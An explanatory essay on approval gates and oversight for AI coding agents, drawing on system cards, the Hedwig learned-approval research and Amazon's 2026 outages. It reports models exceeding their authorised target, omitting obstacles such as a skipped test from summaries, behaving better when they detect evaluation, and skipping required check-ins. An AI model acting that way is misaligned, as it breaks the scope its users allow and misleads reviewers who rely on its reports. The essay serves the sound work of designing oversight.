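A new model may differ in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model family's safety tests, on July 9; the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3; and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. These reports came out eight and eleven weeks apart, about as long as the shop needs to collect 300 page edits, so its record could be out of date almost as soon as it is complete.

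A new model sometimes behaves clearly better than the one it replaces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A team that kept its old restrictions after such a change might be too strict, although an update to the system card six days after its publication warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

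According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

For the shop, these results affect different gates. If the new model takes fewer improper actions, the shop could consider requiring permission for its actions less often. But if the agent can't find the file of sample customers, skips a test and doesn't mention it, a merge reviewer who relies on its summary may approve untested code. The shop could switch to the new model, loosen the permission gate and tighten the merge review, for example by having the reviewer check the test system's own results.

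A record from staged tests may also be a poor guide to real work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discusses OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. An agent that behaves better when it detects a test would earn a clean record that doesn't reflect how it behaves on ordinary tasks. Random checks of real edits largely avoid this problem, as long as the agent can't tell which edits someone will check.

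When a new version arrives, the shop can keep using the old one for page edits while reviewers check all of the new one's work. The shop could also carry over part of the old record. If it counts the 300 old successes as 30, the new model starts at a = 1 and b = 31 and needs about 270 more clean cases to reach a bound of 1%. Counting one-tenth of the old successes is a judgement, though, and even that is too generous if the new model is worse at this kind of work.

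### Agents that learn when to ask

Some researchers want the agent to adjust its own gates. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that uses a developer's approvals, refusals and corrections to learn when it needs to ask. They first surveyed 21 programmers, most of them very experienced. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. But 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

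Hedwig enforces hard constraints, such as never writing to the production settings folder, through ordinary software that the language model can't override. It adds softer guidance, such as preferring existing functions to new files, to the model's instructions when relevant.

For an action that no hard constraint settles, a separate program calculates a score from 13 features. They include the size of the change, how much of the system it could affect, whether it involves security, how the developer answered similar requests, and how confident the model says it is. The method is logistic regression:

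score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

Each x is a feature, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature raises or lowers the score. The designers estimate the starting weights. After every decision, the program adjusts them so that the score would have been closer to 1 for an approval or 0 for a refusal.

In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, Hedwig silently runs actions that score above 0.90. It also runs those between 0.20 and 0.90, but lists them for inspection afterwards. It stops to ask only when an action scores below 0.20. If the score is read as the chance that the developer would approve, an action with a one-in-four chance of approval goes ahead. That may be acceptable for an edit the developer can reverse, but Hedwig doesn't yet account for reversibility, so at the shop, hard constraints would have to cover every irreversible action.

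Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real ones. They made up 20 decisions for each and trained Hedwig on each set three times. Hedwig then made 11 changes to a small program. Another model judged that the cautious developer would have wanted to be asked about four of them and the permissive developer about none.

| | Cautious: needed check-ins made | Cautious: unnecessary check-ins | Permissive: unnecessary check-ins |
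|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code twice failed to ask before changing how a function is called, though its instructions required approval for that. Hedwig did better for the cautious developer and worse for the permissive one. The comparison included only one run in each condition, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. It also excluded Claude Code's standard permission prompts.

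A more basic objection is that past approvals may result from fatigue, a risk Salerno and colleagues warn about for repeated approvals generally. Hedwig takes an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer prefers fewer check-ins. A typical Claude Code user, who approves 97% of requests, would meet that threshold. Someone as inattentive as the paid testers who had seen 50 or more prompts would also meet it, even if every request were dangerous.

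Hedwig could then make the problem harder to detect, because once it stops prompting for approval of a kind of action, the developer has fewer chances to refuse one and the program gets less evidence that it was wrong. But with fewer prompts, the developer may pay more attention to each, which would make the answers better evidence.

Hedwig has some protection against this. It records how carefully developers review changes, and it keeps checks on security-sensitive files whatever the approval rate. Developers can see its learned weights and withdraw trust from one part of a project without resetting the rest. But the 90% rule depends only on the share of approvals, and Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight. That would help when preferences change, but it could make the problem worse when a developer has recently become tired.

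The learned weights are another reason for caution. In a separate exercise with three invented developers, the program learned in every case to count the model's stated confidence more heavily in favour of automatic approval. But agents can be badly overconfident, as those using GPT-5.2-Codex were when they judged finished code.

More surprisingly, the weight for risky types of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer, and towards asking first for the permissive one. Other features may have absorbed the effect, or the paper's description may reverse the signs. Either way, a team using such a system should test how it handles actions known to be dangerous before trusting the weights.

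A safer version would learn from how the work turned out. The team could train it on audited changes and planted tests, and leave out approvals that took only a few seconds. The system could then suggest which gate to loosen next, and the team could require as many checked cases as for any other gate.

### Amazon's response to its outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that one lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing their account details and prices. Amazon's response and the reasons for it are in dispute.

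The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to the same report. Roytburg writes that the newspaper saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting about the outages, and that the reference to generative AI was removed before the meeting.

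Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. The wiki could also have misled an engineer who read it directly, but in this case the AI tool passed on the error.

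NDTV summarises a Business Insider report of a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, under which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, these systems directly affect customers and include ordering and payments. If the rule covers every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, it is consistent with Amazon's denial that it introduced approvals specifically for AI-assisted work.

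According to documents quoted in *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, some failures occurred because a rule requiring two people to authorise a change was either missing or bypassed. Amazon's retail technology chief, Dave Treadwell, wrote that temporary "controlled friction" would accompany investment in more durable safeguards. If the documents are right about the failures, enforcing the existing rule may matter more than adding a new one.

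A sign-off rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered the incident Amazon describes, because the AI supplied advice, not code. A senior engineer might have noticed that the wiki was out of date, but only if they reviewed the change and knew where the advice came from. Such a rule also leaves a few engineers to review the work of many, and they may read less of each change as a result.

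### Choosing a response to a failure

A team can quickly add an approval step after a failure, but other measures may deal with that failure better. In a gradual release, the team gives a new version to a small share of customers and watches for problems before extending it to everyone. With automatic rollback, software restores the old version when errors pass a set level.

Suppose a fault stops the shop's customers from ordering. It does 720 times as much damage if it affects all of them for six hours as it does if it affects 5% of them for ten minutes before a rollback, and limiting the damage this way doesn't require anyone to spot the fault by reading the code.

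Subtler faults take longer to appear. If the shop gets 1,000 orders a day and gives the new version to 5% of customers, about 50 orders a day go through that version. A fault that breaks one order in 50 has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in a day and a 95% chance within three days. This is the same calculation as for the clean record. A small shop has fewer orders to learn from, so it has to extend its releases more slowly than Amazon does.

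| Response | Works best against | Doesn't prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New approval | Mistakes a knowledgeable person can recognise beforehand | Faults the approver misses and actions that bypass the gate | Time and delay on every change |
| Gradual release | Faults that soon cause visible errors | Silent faults, and changes that affect everyone at once | Slower releases |
| Automatic rollback | Faults in code that the old version doesn't have | Lost or corrupted data, and leaked information | Building and testing it, and unnecessary rollbacks |
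| Narrower access | Actions the agent or engineer never needs | Mistakes within the remaining permissions | Setting permissions, and blocked work |

If the account page let customers see each other's phone numbers, gradual release would limit how many could see them, but automatic rollback probably wouldn't start, because nothing would produce an error. A migration that rewrites the whole customer table can't start with 5% of customers unless the shop designs it that way. Both changes are still worth reviewing carefully beforehand. Amazon's documents also mention data corruption that took hours to undo and that restoring the old code wouldn't have repaired.

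Some failures are better addressed by narrowing access than by adding an approval. One of Amazon's cloud services was disrupted in December 2025. The Financial Times linked the disruption to Amazon's coding tool Kiro, but Amazon attributed it to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), GeekWire reports. If Amazon is right, fixing the role would protect the service from both people and agents, while a new approval would work only if someone noticed the excessive permissions each time.

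AI companies release the models themselves in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes during research, then using them internally under close monitoring, and only then releasing them to the public.

After a failure, the team should work out which of these measures would have prevented it or reduced its impact. Requiring approval is a sensible temporary measure while the team builds the others, and Amazon's reported 90-day limit is a good feature of its reset. DORA's warning about adding approvals after production failures applies most strongly to approvals that nobody plans to remove.

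The end date shouldn't remove the approval automatically. If the shop fully checks 150 changes in 90 days and finds no failures, it can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 2%. If the team has built a rollback in that time, it can test the rollback directly by releasing a deliberately broken page to a test copy of the site and seeing whether the old version comes back.
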